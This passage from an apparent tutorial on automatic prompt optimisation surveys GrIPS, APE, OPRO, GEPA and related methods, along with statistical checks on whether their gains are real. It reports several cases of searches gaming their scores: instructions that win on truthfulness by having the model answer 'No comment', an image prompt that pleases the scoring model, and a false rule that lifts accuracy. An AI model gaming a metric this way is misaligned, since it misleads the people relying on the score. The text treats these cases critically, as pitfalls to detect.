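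Even with 100 examples, an edit can score highest by chance. Suppose that none of the five edits in the first round makes a real difference. The original is then one of six equally good instructions, so if chance alone decides their order and there are no ties, the search would accept a useless edit five times in six. The current instruction is harder to beat in later rounds because it has already won by luck, but over ten rounds the search would still accept between two and three useless edits on average.

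An edit's acceptance is not evidence that it helped. A simple safeguard is to score the original and final instructions on fresh examples and go back to the original if the final one no longer scores higher.

### The same edits with other search strategies

Pan and colleagues kept the four edits and replaced the rule for deciding what to edit next. Their hill climbing has essentially the same form as GrIPS. They also tried five strategies that are less likely to get stuck:

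- Simulated annealing sometimes accepts a worse instruction. In the standard version, the probability is $e^{(s_{\text{new}} - s_{\text{old}})/T}$, where $s$ is the score and $T$ a "temperature" that falls during the search. At a temperature of 2, an instruction that scores two points lower has a 37% chance of acceptance, and at 0.5 it has a 2% chance.
- A genetic algorithm keeps a population of instructions and edits the better ones. Another version also uses crossover, which joins part of one instruction to part of another.
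- Tabu search keeps a list of instructions it may not revisit, which pushes it away from places it has already explored.
- Harmony search divides instructions into segments and builds each new one by taking every segment from a randomly chosen earlier instruction. It then occasionally edits a segment.

They tested these strategies on the eight tasks that Prasad and colleagues had used, starting from one general instruction that told the model to read the task carefully and listed the possible answers. They gave every method 45 minutes on GPT-2 large. On GPT-3 babbage, they limited GrIPS to 10 rounds and the other methods to 50.

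| Strategy | Accuracy, GPT-2 large | Accuracy, GPT-3 babbage | API calls for babbage |
|---|---|---|---|
| GrIPS | 53.67 | 54.41 | 7,740 |
| Hill climbing | 53.83 | 56.25 | 10,588 |
| Simulated annealing | 53.92 | 54.92 | 13,900 |
| Genetic algorithm, edits only | 53.21 | 56.04 | 10,098 |
| Genetic algorithm with crossover | 54.38 | 56.63 | 13,367 |
| Tabu search | 54.18 | 54.63 | 1,752 |
| Harmony search | 55.04 | 59.63 | 5,494 |

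Harmony search was the only strategy with a clear advantage on babbage, and it needed fewer calls than GrIPS. It can combine good segments from different instructions, such as an improved opening from one version and an improved ending from another. Tabu search matched GrIPS with less than a quarter of the calls.

Pan and colleagues conclude that all six strategies achieved non-trivial improvements over GrIPS, but their figures don't support this. Tabu search was 0.2 points ahead on babbage, with a standard deviation of 0.8, and the genetic algorithm without crossover was behind GrIPS on GPT-2 large. Hill climbing's result on babbage was probably due in part to the additional rounds. When every method was limited to 8,000 calls, its lead over GrIPS shrank from 1.8 points to 0.8. Simulated annealing did better with the limit (56.87%) than without it (54.92%), which suggests that differences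 of a point or two are mostly noise.

None of these scores reaches the 59.8% majority baseline that Prasad and colleagues reported for the same tasks. The best was 59.75%, from harmony search under the 8,000-call limit. Better search strategies raised the scores, but with these small models and a general starting instruction, the edited instructions did no better than always giving the most common answer.

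### What the edited instructions look like

Some of the edits that Prasad and colleagues' search accepted simplified the instruction. Others made it incoherent but still raised accuracy. This is possible because the search selects instructions by score, without checking what they mean.

An edit can even reverse an instruction's meaning. Suppose the instruction is "Answer yes if the review is favourable and no if it is critical". Swapping "favourable" and "critical" leaves a grammatical sentence that asks for the wrong answers. A model that follows instructions well would get almost everything wrong, so the search would reject the edit. A weaker model may respond mostly to the presence of words such as "review", "yes" and "no". If it happens to get a few more examples right with the reversed version, the search will keep the edit.

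A picture prompt from *Plum* shows how far the wording can drift. Pan and colleagues applied harmony search and the same kinds of edits to prompts for Stable Diffusion 2.1, which generates images from text. Another model scored the images for how well they matched the original request. The search started from this prompt:

"A cat prowling in a library at night, books and shadows, silent observer"

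It ended with this one:

"A Is that true? Not at all cat prowling in shadows And books shadows"

The new prompt no longer mentions the library or the night. "Is that true? Not at all" has nothing to do with the picture and probably came from the paraphrasing model, since the other edits can only rearrange or remove existing words. Yet the average score across the displayed images rose from 50.0 to 80.6. Pan and colleagues suggest that the opening question adds a sense of mystery. A simpler explanation is that the search found text the scoring model happened to rate highly.

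The final instruction is worth reading before use, because GrIPS may have deleted a phrase that mattered for rare cases, such as what to do with an empty review. The score set may have contained too few of those cases for the deletion to lower the score.

### What phrase edits cannot do

GrIPS can't add new information. If the labels depend on a rule missing from the instruction, such as counting a sarcastic compliment as negative, deleting, swapping and restoring phrases won't supply it. Paraphrasing brings in new words but is meant to preserve the meaning. The search therefore works best when the instruction already contains everything the model needs, along with some text that lowers accuracy.

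Replacing the small paraphrasing model with a more capable one loosens this limit. When Pan and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to edit worked examples for a mathematics test, it explained the word "keystrokes" and added "(inclusive)" after a range of numbers. Both additions state facts about the question that the original wording left out.

*SPRIG* (Zhang, Ergen and colleagues, 2024) supplied the new text in advance. Its aim was to find a good system prompt, the general instructions that come before any particular task. The researchers collected 300 human-written components, mostly single sentences such as "Let's think step by step", and used GPT-4o to expand the set to 9,000. A genetic algorithm then added, rephrased, swapped, deleted and merged components, and GPT-4o suggested further ones to add.

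On three open models with roughly 7 to 12 billion weights, the resulting prompts raised the average score across 42 benchmarks by about 10% over an empty system prompt. The search came to favour components that asked for step-by-step reasoning or for a way of working, such as breaking the question down first. It selected role descriptions, like "you are an AI assistant", less often than chance would have. Adding components helped most in the early rounds. Rephrasing and swapping, the only ones of these edits available to GrIPS, mattered more later, once the prompt had its main content.

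This search needed far more computation than GrIPS. Zhang and colleagues first scored 10,000 random combinations of components to train a smaller model that predicts how well a prompt will do, so that the search could discard weak prompts without testing them. The predicted ranking matched the true ranking only moderately well, with a rank correlation of 0.59.

For long prompts, the size of an edit matters too. *Grammar-Guided Evolutionary Search for Discrete Prompt Optimisation* (Hazman, Pham and colleagues, 2025) divides a prompt into sections, such as the task, the output format and the solved examples, and edits each separately. Its search can edit a word, a phrase or a sentence, whereas GrIPS always edits phrases. The search evolves short programs that list which edits to make and where. These programs can also drop whole sections, summarise text, and choose which of five solved examples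 to include and in what order. A local search then adjusts the best program, using an estimate of each variant's performance that takes little compute to decide which ones to test.

Hazman and colleagues' method did better than RLPrompt and two methods in which a language model rewrites the prompt, in tests on three relatively small models and four specialised tasks. The other three methods all sometimes made performance much worse, while theirs improved it in almost every combination of task and model and did little harm in the rest. They argue that a small model tends to damage a prompt when it rewrites the whole thing. Small, targeted edits are safer with such models, though they can't introduce much that is new.

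GrIPS also returns one instruction to use for every input. *TEMPERA* (2022) trains a network by reinforcement learning to choose the edits, and can choose them separately for each input. On news topics, where GrIPS falls well short of a hand-written prompt, *TEMPERA* beat both, with 81.3% for a single prompt and 84.3% when it edited the prompt for each article. On film reviews, which are easier, editing for each input made almost no difference (91.9% against 92.0%). *TEMPERA* can also reorder the solved examples and change the label words, so its lead over GrIPS doesn't come only from choosing phrase edits better.

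## Having a language model rewrite the instruction

GrIPS can reorder, shorten and reword an instruction, but it can't add a rule that the instruction lacks. A capable language model can add one by reading some examples of the task, working out what they require and writing that down. Instruction optimisers replace GrIPS's phrase edits with such a model and keep the rest of its search.

### The shared loop

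An instruction optimiser uses two models, which may be copies of the same one: the task model, and an optimiser model that writes new instructions for it. A typical search repeats these steps:

1. Run the current instruction on a batch of training examples.
2. Collect the examples that the task model got wrong.
3. Show them to the optimiser model with the current instruction, and ask for a better one.
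4. Score the new instruction on labelled examples.
5. Choose which instructions to keep for the next round.

The methods differ mainly in what the optimiser model receives in step 3 and how many instructions remain after step 5. Two of the early methods, APE and OPRO, don't use mistakes.

### Guessing the instruction from solved examples: APE

*Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (Zhou, Muresanu et al., 2022) introduced Automatic Prompt Engineer (APE), in which the optimiser model is given a few solved examples and proposes an instruction that fits them. From "cat, cats" and "box, boxes" it might propose "Write the plural of the word". By default, APE collects 50 proposals, scores them on the task model and returns the best. To save queries, it first scores every proposal on a few examples, then tests only the promising ones on more.

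On 24 small language tasks with InstructGPT, the instructions APE chose did at least as well as human-written ones on every task. Averaged over the middle half of the results, APE's instructions scored 0.810 and the human ones 0.749. Selection matters because many of the instructions a model guesses are bad. On one of the harder tasks, half of the strongest model's guesses were off-topic.

Zhou and colleagues also asked the model for variations on the best instructions and scored them. The average quality of the pool rose for about three rounds, but the best instruction usually stayed the same, so APE leaves this step out by default. Plain accuracy matched test results more closely than the probability of the right answer, which the researchers had expected to be the better score because it is finer-grained.

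The choice of score can also lead to useless instructions. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, some of APE's instructions scored very high on truthfulness by getting the model to answer "No comment".

### Written criticism: ProTeGi

ProTeGi does use mistakes to improve the instruction. Pryzant, Iter and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic Prompt Optimization with "Gradient Descent" and Beam Search*, split step 3 into two requests. The first shows the optimiser model a group of four errors and asks what flaw in the instruction could have caused them. The second asks it to edit the instruction to fix that flaw. Pryzant and colleagues call the model's criticism a "gradient" because it indicates a direction in which to change the prompt.

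The method uses a beam search that keeps four instructions. In each of six rounds, it runs every instruction on 64 examples, gets four criticisms for each group of errors, makes one edit per criticism and adds two paraphrases of each edit. It then randomly picks eight of the new versions of each instruction, which gives 32 candidates to score.

Testing every candidate instruction equally would waste queries on those that are clearly bad. Pryzant and colleagues tried several ways of giving the better ones more tests, and one of the simplest is successive halving. With a budget of 1,536 tests, 32 candidates could get 48 each. Successive halving instead gives each candidate 16 tests, then the better half 32 more, then the better half of those 64 more. The last eight have then had 112 tests each, and the best four go through.

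Pryzant and colleagues tested ProTeGi by having GPT-3.5 detect hate speech, fake news, Arabic sarcasm, and attempts to get a chatbot to break its rules. ProTeGi improved on the starting instruction by 15.3% on average. It beat an APE-style search by 3.9% and a method that edits phrases as GrIPS does by 8.2%, though each test set had only 150 examples.

### Showing the model its past attempts: OPRO

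OPRO, the method in *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023), gives the optimiser model a list of earlier instructions with their accuracies, sorted from worst to best, and a few examples of the task. It does not give the model errors or criticism. The model writes up to eight new instructions per round, and OPRO adds them and their accuracies to the list.

The idea is that a model can identify what high-scoring instructions have in common. Yang and colleagues tested this on a simpler problem, finding the slope and intercept of a line from past guesses and their errors. When the error fell over the successive guesses (8, 7), (8, 6) and (8, 5), GPT-4 was the most likely of three models to try (8, 4) next.

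The prompt experiments used GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The task model was PaLM 2-L, a Google model that had not been further trained to follow instructions.

| Instruction | Written by | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 34.0 |
| "Let's think step by step." | A person | 71.8 |
| "Let's work this out in a step by step way…" | APE | 58.8 |
| "Take a deep breath and work on this problem step-by-step." | OPRO, instruction-tuned PaLM 2-L | 80.2 |
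| "Break this down." | OPRO, PaLM 2-L | 79.9 |
| A sentence about "numerical command and clear thinking" | OPRO, GPT-4 | 74.5 |

The OPRO rows show the instructions with the highest test accuracy from each search, so these figures are probably slightly too high. GPT-4 wrote the weakest of the three, which shows that a stronger optimiser model doesn't guarantee a better instruction. APE's sentence, found with InstructGPT, beat "Let's think step by step" by 2.3 points on that model but trailed it by 13 points here, so an instruction may suit only the model it was found with.

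According to *A Systematic Survey on Large Language Models for Evolutionary Optimization* (2025), OPRO's results depend heavily on the optimiser model, and smaller models struggle to use a long history of attempts. The search also takes many rounds. *Revisiting OPRO* (2024), which tested small models as optimisers, ran it for 100 rounds and scored each round's instructions on 3.5% of GSM8K's training problems.

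### Combining prompts, and adding examples: EvoPrompt and MIPRO

EvoPrompt, also from 2023, is a genetic algorithm like the ones Pan and colleagues tried with GrIPS's edits, but it uses a language model to change and combine the prompts. The model might combine "Decide whether the review is positive" and "Read to the end before answering" into "Read the whole review, then decide whether it is positive". Pan and colleagues' crossover could only have joined pieces of the two texts.

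MIPRO searches for instructions and solved examples together. It is part of DSPy, a framework for building programs that call language models in several steps, each with its own prompt. MIPRO first runs the program on training examples and keeps successful runs as solved examples for the prompts. It also has a model propose instructions for each step. It then tries combinations of the two using a form of Bayesian optimisation, which estimates from the scores which choices tend to appear in good combinations and favours them in later trials.

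In *GEPA*, Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025) ran the current version, MIPROv2, with 18 instructions and 18 sets of demonstrations for each step. That gives 324 combinations for one step and about 11 billion for a four-step program, which is too many to test, so the estimates are essential. MIPROv2 ran the program between 2,270 and 6,926 times per task.

### GEPA: learning from the full record of a run

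GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, also optimises programs that contain several prompts. It differs from MIPRO mainly in that its optimiser model reads a record of the run as well as the score. The record includes each step's input, output and reasoning, the results of any tools, and any text the scoring produced, such as a compiler's error messages. Agrawal and colleagues argue that a single score discards most of this information.

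GEPA divides the labelled examples into training and validation sets. It starts with a pool that contains only the original program and repeats these steps:

1. Pick a program from the pool, and one of its prompts to revise. The prompts take turns.
2. Run the program on three training examples, keeping the full record, the scores and any written feedback.
3. Give all of this to the optimiser model with the current prompt, and ask for a new prompt.
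4. Run the new version on the same three examples. Discard it if the average score hasn't improved.
5. Otherwise, score it on the whole validation set and add it to the pool.

When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the program with the highest average score on the validation set. The request in step 3 asks the model to include any specialised facts about the task, because the task model may not have them later.

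#### One revision, step by step

In PUPA, one of the test tasks, a trusted model receives a user's question and writes a request to a more powerful outside model without passing on personal details. The seed prompt for this step asked, in two short sentences, for a request that would let the outside model help without learning anything private. It scored 82.26 on the validation set.

Suppose, as an invented example of a failure that leads to a revision, that a user wants a translation of an email to "my landlord, Maria Lopez", which mentions her address. The trusted model passes on the whole email. The answer is good, but the feedback scores quality and leaked details separately, and it shows that the name and address leaked. The criticism is that the prompt asks for privacy without explaining what counts as private or what to replace it with. GEPA gets the criticism and the rewritten prompt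 from a single request, while ProTeGi makes two.

The actual revised prompt is several hundred words long. It lists names, dates, locations and web addresses as details to remove or generalise, and suggests neutral placeholders. It also covers particular kinds of request, such as translation, where the model should include only the text that needs translating, and only if that text isn't private. This version scored 90.99, and two later revisions reached 94.44 and 94.67.

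#### Choosing which prompt to revise

If GEPA always revised the program with the best average, it would keep polishing one approach. Instead it looks for programs that do best on particular examples. Suppose that the pool holds three programs and the validation set has four examples:

| | Example 1 | Example 2 | Example 3 | Example 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
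| Program B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Program C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.50 |

C is never better than A and is worse on example 3, so GEPA drops it. The remaining programs form the Pareto front, which means no other program does at least as well on every example and better on at least one. A has the top score on three examples and B on one, so GEPA picks A for revision 75% of the time and B 25%. B has a low average score, but its prompt contains what is needed to solve example 4.

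Agrawal and colleagues tested this rule on four tasks with Qwen3 8B, an open model with eight billion weights. GEPA gained 12.4 points on average, compared with 6.1 when it always revised the best program and 5.1 with a beam search that kept four programs.

#### Merging

GEPA can also merge two programs descended from the same original. If one has a better prompt for searching and the other a better prompt for answering, the merged program takes both improved prompts. If both have changed the same prompt, it takes the version from the program with the higher score. GEPA merges two programs only if both score at least as well as their common ancestor and at least one prompt has changed in just one of them.

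Merging raised GPT-4.1 mini's average score from 65.2 to 66.4 but lowered Qwen3 8B's from 54.9 to 52.4. On IFBench, which tests how well a model follows precise instructions, Qwen3 8B fell from 38.6 to 28.2, below the 36.9 it scored without any optimisation. Agrawal and colleagues attribute the lower scores to the timing of the merges, which they had set identically for both models.

#### Results against reinforcement learning and MIPRO

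The main comparison is with GRPO, the reinforcement learning algorithm that RLPE uses to train a prompt writer. Here GRPO instead trained the task model's own weights, using 24,000 runs per task. The scores are for Qwen3 8B.

| Task | No optimisation | GRPO | MIPROv2 | GEPA | Runs used by GEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions needing several documents) | 42.3 | 43.3 | 55.3 | 62.3 | 6,871 |
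| IFBench (precise instructions) | 36.9 | 35.9 | 36.2 | 38.6 | 3,593 |
| HoVer (finding evidence for claims) | 35.3 | 38.7 | 47.3 | 52.3 | 7,051 |
| PUPA (privacy) | 80.8 | 86.7 | 81.6 | 91.9 | 2,426 |
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 27.3 | 38.0 | 20.0 | 32.0 | 1,839 |
| LiveBench-Math | 48.7 | 51.3 | 46.6 | 52.0 | 1,839 |
| Average | 45.2 | 48.9 | 47.8 | 54.9 | 3,936 |

GEPA beat MIPROv2 on every task, using nearly the same number of runs. It also beat GRPO on every task except AIME, though its lead on LiveBench-Math amounts to less than one test question.

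Agrawal and colleagues report that GEPA needed up to 35 times fewer runs than GRPO. That figure comes from IFBench and counts only the 678 runs GEPA took to find its best prompt. The search continued to 3,593 runs, because nobody could have known at run 678 that it would find nothing better. Over all six tasks, GEPA used about six times fewer runs than GRPO. The GRPO budget was also modest compared with other work the paper mentions, which uses hundreds of thousands of runs, so longer training might have closed some of the gap.

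GPT-4.1 mini, whose weights are private, averaged 53.0 over the six tasks without optimisation, 58.7 with MIPROv2, 59.1 with TextGrad and 65.2 with GEPA. TextGrad extends ProTeGi's written criticism to programs with several steps.

### Whether the criticism works like a gradient

ProTeGi, TextGrad and similar methods use terms from model training. GEPA's code page also calls its feedback the text counterpart of a gradient. In ordinary training, the chain rule works backwards from the error to the output and then to the weights. In the text version, a language model describes how the answer should change, then how the prompt should change to produce that answer, and finally writes the updated prompt.

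*Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (Melcer, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether the comparison with gradients predicts how automatic prompt optimisation behaves. The tests used Claude 3.7 Sonnet on graduate-level science questions, puzzles about who is lying, and arithmetic with made-up operations.

| Change to the search | Expected if criticism were a gradient | Result |
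|---|---|---|
| Put wrong answers in the training examples | Much worse prompts | No significant loss on any dataset |
| Ask for a new prompt in one request instead of three | Worse prompts | Significantly worse only on the lying puzzles |
| Go through the same 30 examples ten times | Accuracy on those examples keeps rising | It levelled off after about one pass |
| Do the same with wrong answers | The prompt teaches the wrong answers | It didn't |

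Melcer and colleagues ran each setting 30 times when the search accepted every revision, enough to detect a large effect about four times in five. When the search checked each new prompt on validation data, they ran only five trials, which would usually miss even a large effect. Their finding therefore rests mainly on the searches without that check, and it comes from one model.

They conclude that the optimiser model mostly adds general advice that doesn't depend on the correct answers, such as to reason step by step or keep the answer short enough to fit a length limit. Asking the model to improve the prompt, with no examples, also raised accuracy on the science questions and the arithmetic, but asking it to reword the prompt without changing the meaning did not. Searches that used feedback still did better than searches without it on the lying puzzles and the arithmetic.

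A prompt can improve for the wrong reason. In the lying puzzles, the right answer for a person is occasionally "unknown", but Claude gave that answer far too often. During one search, it answered "unknown" for all three people in a puzzle. A second model, acting as critic, claimed that all three were telling the truth, although the status of one couldn't be determined. The feedback included the claim that such puzzles always have definite answers, and the next prompt made this a rule. The rule is false, but it raised accuracy because "unknown" is rarely right. Melcer and colleagues tested the eight sections of a later version of the prompt separately and found that this rule was the part that mattered.

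They also asked why checking prompts on validation data sometimes helps. On the lying puzzles, producing five versions per round and keeping the best did better than accepting every revision, but producing one version and rejecting it if it was worse did not. The benefit there seems to come from having more prompts to choose from.

Feedback may matter more on other tasks. Claude already knew how to approach these three, and the starting prompts were missing little except general advice. Wrong feedback would probably do more harm on a task like PUPA, where the prompt has to specify what to remove.

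### Choosing which examples to optimise on: p1

Gao and colleagues found that training on two well-chosen mathematics problems produced a better prompt than training on all 30. Their method, p1, chooses problems on which good and bad prompts get clearly different results. Suppose that there are 16 candidate prompts, and that their chances of success on four problems are:

| | Prompts 1 to 8 | Prompts 9 to 16 |
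|---|---|---|
| Problem A | 80% | 20% |
| Problem B | 50% | 50% |
| Problem C | 20% | 80% |
| Problem D | 70% | 30% |

With one answer per prompt, A and B look equally variable, since about half the answers are right on each. But the variation on B is pure chance, while A separates the prompts. The measured variance has two parts:

$$\text{measured variance} = \text{chance in the answers} + \text{real differences between prompts}$$

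For A this is 0.16 + 0.09, and for B it is 0.25 + 0. p1 isolates the second part by collecting many answers from each prompt, estimating the first part and subtracting it.

p1 then compares sets of problems, because differences between prompts on one problem can cancel those on another. Every prompt averages 50% on A and C, so that pair can't distinguish the prompts. On A and D, the averages are 75% and 25%, so that pair is a good choice. By default, p1 looks for the best pair. Gao and colleagues considered using the ratio of the two parts instead, but this favours problems that are almost always answered correctly or almost always answered incorrectly, where there is little chance variation.

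Measuring the variances requires many model answers. For the 30 AIME problems, Gao and colleagues collected 128 answers per problem for each of 16 prompts, 61,440 in total.

The best prompt from p1 also raised accuracy on the 2026 AIME, from 54.4% to 62.2%. GEPA didn't improve accuracy on the 2025 AIME with the same model, scoring 46.9% compared with 47.0% without optimisation, and giving it p1's chosen pair didn't help. GEPA's prompt contained geometry facts that seem to come from particular training problems, while p1's contained instructions to think aloud and include doubts and dead ends. With a smaller Qwen3 model, p1's gain on the 2025 AIME shrank to 1.4 points.

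On IFBench, where the same prompts work best for most questions, GEPA reached 39.1%, while p1, using 16 of the 64 questions, reached 37.4%. Selecting examples this way is therefore worthwhile only when different prompts work best for different examples.

### What rewriting adds, and what it costs

The main advantage of rewriting over phrase edits and token search is that it can add information about the task to the prompt. GEPA's seed prompt for the second document search in HotpotQA was nine words long and only named the input and output. The final version explains that the first search has already used the original question, so the second should look for what is still missing. It gives the example of a question about a whole region where the documents found so far cover only one parish. GrIPS couldn't have produced this explanation from the seed prompt, and AutoPrompt's tokens couldn't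 have conveyed it to a reader.

The information can also come from outside the examples. Agrawal and colleagues had GPT-4o write programs for a new AMD chip, with compiler errors and extracts from the technical manuals as feedback. One prompt from this search, which includes a warning against functions that the chip's library may not support, raised the average use of the chip's vector hardware from 4.3% to 26.9%. GEPA optimised the prompt on the same programming tasks used to measure this gain, so the gain on new tasks may be smaller.

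A person can check the rewritten instruction because it is readable. Someone who knew the lying puzzles would notice that the rule against "unknown" is false, but could not find such a shortcut in a string of trigger tokens.

Most of the cost comes from running and scoring the task model, not from writing prompts. With GPT-4.1 mini, GEPA requested a rewrite between 21 and 92 times per task. The six searches cost $86 in total, compared with $76 for MIPROv2. Validation accounts for most of the runs, so a smaller validation set would lower the cost but make the choice between prompts less reliable.

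The task model must process the finished prompt's few hundred extra words with every input. MIPROv2's prompts can be even longer because they include solved examples, and GEPA's were up to 9.2 times shorter. On every task but AIME, Agrawal and colleagues gave GEPA more labelled data than the 100 examples GrIPS uses, with 150 training and 300 validation examples on three of the six tasks. Someone also had to write the code that turned each result into useful feedback.

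## Checking that the gain is real

A search keeps whichever prompt scored highest, so it nearly always ends with a better score than it started with. Six checks help to separate a real improvement from a lucky or misleading one:

1. Measure the final prompt on test examples that played no part in the search.
2. Compare it with the majority baseline.
3. Compare it with a hand-written prompt that someone has put some effort into.
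4. Compare it with a prompt that contains solved examples.
5. Repeat the whole search with several random seeds, the numbers that fix a program's random choices.
6. Give every method the same number of queries to the task model.

### How much luck adds to the best score

Suppose that a search produces 50 prompts, all with a true accuracy of 70%, and tests each on 100 examples. The standard error, the typical distance between a measured accuracy and the true one, is

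$$\sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{100}} \approx 0.046$$

or 4.6 points. If the prompts' errors are independent, the highest of 50 scores lies on average about 2.25 standard errors above the true value. The winner therefore appears to be about 80% accurate, a gain of ten points that doesn't exist.

The table gives this false gain, in points, for other numbers of prompts and examples.

| Equally good prompts compared | 100 examples | 400 examples | 1,000 examples |
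|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.3 | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| 50 | 10.3 | 5.2 | 3.3 |
| 500 | 13.9 | 7.0 | 4.4 |

The errors are rarely independent. If the correlation between the prompts' scores is 0.75, the false gain from testing 50 prompts on 100 examples halves to about five points.

Choosing the highest scorer is still sensible when the prompts really differ, but the winner needs to be tested again on new examples. If the prompts' true accuracies also vary by about 4.6 points around the average, the best of 50 will appear to be 14.6 points above average, and about half of that gain will be real.

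Mitra and Mahmud (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, measured how much of the gain remains on test examples. They had GPT-5 rewrite prompts for two smaller models, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1 mini, on tasks in law, general knowledge, mathematics, instruction following and privacy. In the 17 runs that returned a changed prompt, accuracy rose by an average of 7.9 points on validation examples and 5.2 points on test examples, so the gain was about a third smaller on test examples. Each run tried at most three new prompts, so luck in choosing among them could have raised the validation gain only a little. But the validation sets had only about 14 to 32 questions, and GPT-5 had read them while rewriting.

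In one run, the task was to decide whether a statement counts as hearsay under US law. GPT-4.1 mini's validation accuracy rose from 76% to 96%, but its test score rose only from 35 to 36 correct answers out of 49.

The optimiser must also have no access to the test set. Mitra and Mahmud deliberately gave an optimiser the test examples as feedback, and accuracy on those examples was 95.3%, compared with 73.4% without that feedback. Training and test examples can also overlap by accident. Chen (2026), in *Simplicity Goes Far*, reran the reinforcement learning method StablePrompt and had to remove such an overlap from one benchmark.

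Held-out scores are noisy, so a small difference between two of them means little. *The Optimizer Is the Agent* (2026) describes an AI agent that searches for prompts and keeps notes on what it learns. Adding mathematical hints raised its training accuracy from 60% to 66.7%, but validation accuracy fell slightly below the baseline, so the agent reversed course. The prompt it finally chose, which it had never validated, scored 52.0% on 150 test examples, compared with 49.3% for the prompt with the best validation score. The paper suggests that the agent's accumulated understanding was a more reliable guide than validation scores, but a difference of four questions is weak evidence for that.

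### Baselines that need no search

The majority baseline takes a minute to compute and can overturn a result, as it did for GrIPS on GPT-2 XL.

The hand-written prompt used for comparison should be one that a competent person would use. On IFBench, which tests how well models follow precise instructions, Mitra and Mahmud's starting prompt described the task as "Answer the user's request." With a rewritten prompt that included instructions to list every constraint, plan the answer and check it, GPT-4.1 mini's test accuracy rose by 23.8 points. A person could have written much the same instructions, so comparing against such a bare prompt exaggerates the benefit of the search.

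Copying a baseline score from another paper is also unsafe. On AIME 2025, Qwen3 8B scored 27.3% without optimisation in the original GEPA experiments and 47.3% in Chen's. The 20-point difference is about four times GEPA's gain in the original experiments.

Solved examples are a harder baseline to beat. In *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models*, Krazius, Schlippe and Libbrecht (2026) compared four kinds of prompt on GPT-4o-mini, using 200 test questions from each of six datasets. They gave every method except the plain instruction pools of 100, 200 and 300 labelled examples.

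| Prompt | Average accuracy | Elementary mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Plain instruction | 74.5 | 54.5 |
| Instruction plus 100 to 300 fixed examples | 76.9 to 77.8 | 58.5 to 62.5 |
| Instruction plus the five most similar examples from the pool | 75.8 to 78.3 | 60.5 to 66.0 |
| Instruction rewritten by an optimiser | 74.0 to 74.3 | 51.5 to 56.0 |

The optimised instructions did no better on average than the plain ones. However, the original prompts told the model to give only its answer, and the optimiser had to preserve the output format. This probably ruled out asking the model to reason step by step, which is often the source of the gain. The optimiser was also the researchers' own version of PE2, a method whose code isn't public, and it ran for only three rounds.

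Krazius and colleagues found no significant difference between the best and second-best configurations on any dataset they could test. This is weak evidence about optimisation, because the top two were sometimes variants of one method. On a navigation task, for instance, the test compared 300 fixed examples with 100 and 200.

*Teach Better or Show Smarter?* (NeurIPS 2024) compared optimising a prompt's instruction with optimising its examples, and found that the choice of examples can matter more than the wording of the instruction. Random search, which tries random sets of examples and keeps the best, beat leading instruction optimisers even though it left the starting instruction unchanged.

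The examples were validation questions paired with the model's own answers, which any prompt search already has because it runs its prompts on those questions. Adding some of these examples to the prompt consistently gave better results than optimising instructions alone, and the best combinations of examples and optimised instructions did better than either. Choosing among sets of examples inflates the winning score just as choosing among instructions does, so this baseline also needs a separate test set.

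### Repeated runs, and how often optimisation fails

Repeating a search shows whether a gain came from the method or from one lucky run. In *Prompt Optimization Is a Coin Flip*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran six methods, including APE, OPRO and EvoPrompt, three times each on four tasks with Claude Haiku and equal budgets. They used 20 training questions for each search and scored the final prompts on 100 test questions. In 49% of the 72 runs, the final prompt scored lower than the unoptimised one.

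If optimisation had no effect, about half the runs would end lower by chance, so the title fairly summarises the counts. But the counts give a loss of 0.1 points the same weight as a gain of six. With 72 independent runs, the true failure rate could plausibly lie anywhere between 37% and 60%. The 20 training questions also give a search little to learn from.

On the HelpSteer2 task, all six methods beat the unoptimised prompt with Claude Haiku, by up to 6.8 points. With Amazon's Nova Lite, five of the six scored below the unoptimised prompt on the same task. Across all four tasks with Nova Lite, the methods' average scores were lower than the unoptimised prompt's in 14 of the 24 method-task pairs, equal in three and higher in seven.

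Zhang and colleagues propose that optimisation helps when a task rewards a format that the model can produce but doesn't use by default. A person may notice such a format by reading a few high-scoring answers. Zhang and colleagues suggest a ten-minute test for this kind of room for improvement before starting a search.

They also tested whether a system of two model calls needs a joint search over both prompts, as it would if the best prompt for the second call depended on the prompt used for the first. They tried ten prompts for each call in all 100 combinations and divided the variation in scores between the first prompt, the second prompt and their interaction. The interaction was never significant, so developers can improve the prompts in such a system one at a time and test far fewer combinations. The test costs about $80, and the result might differ for longer chains of calls.

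#### Comparing two prompts question by question

Two prompts can have nearly the same accuracy while getting different questions right. If the prompts are equally good, each is equally likely to be the correct one on any question that only one gets right. McNemar's test uses this to calculate how often chance alone would split those questions at least as unevenly as observed. The table shows the results for four of Mitra and Mahmud's nine comparisons on test data.

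| Task and model | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers broken | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hearsay, GPT-4o-mini | 8 | 9 | 100% |
| General knowledge, GPT-4o-mini | 31 | 23 | 34% |
| Precise instructions, GPT-4.1 mini | 12 | 2 | 1.3% |
| Privacy, GPT-4.1 mini | 10 | 0 | 0.2% |

The last two gains look real, but they are the largest of nine, so selection bias inflates them too. A strict correction multiplies the probabilities by nine, raising them to about 12% for the instructions task and 2% for the privacy task, so only the privacy gain is convincing.

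The number of previously correct answers that a new prompt gets wrong matters in its own right to anyone replacing a prompt already in use. The hearsay prompt changed 17 of 49 outcomes, for a net loss of one. Some of these changes may come from variation between runs, since Mitra and Mahmud also saw results change when they reran an unchanged prompt.

### The same number of queries for every method

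A method that tests more prompts has more chances to find a good one, so an elaborate optimiser may win only because it uses more queries. Chen built a control for this that works like APE, so it doesn't train the model that writes the prompts or use examples that earlier prompts got wrong.

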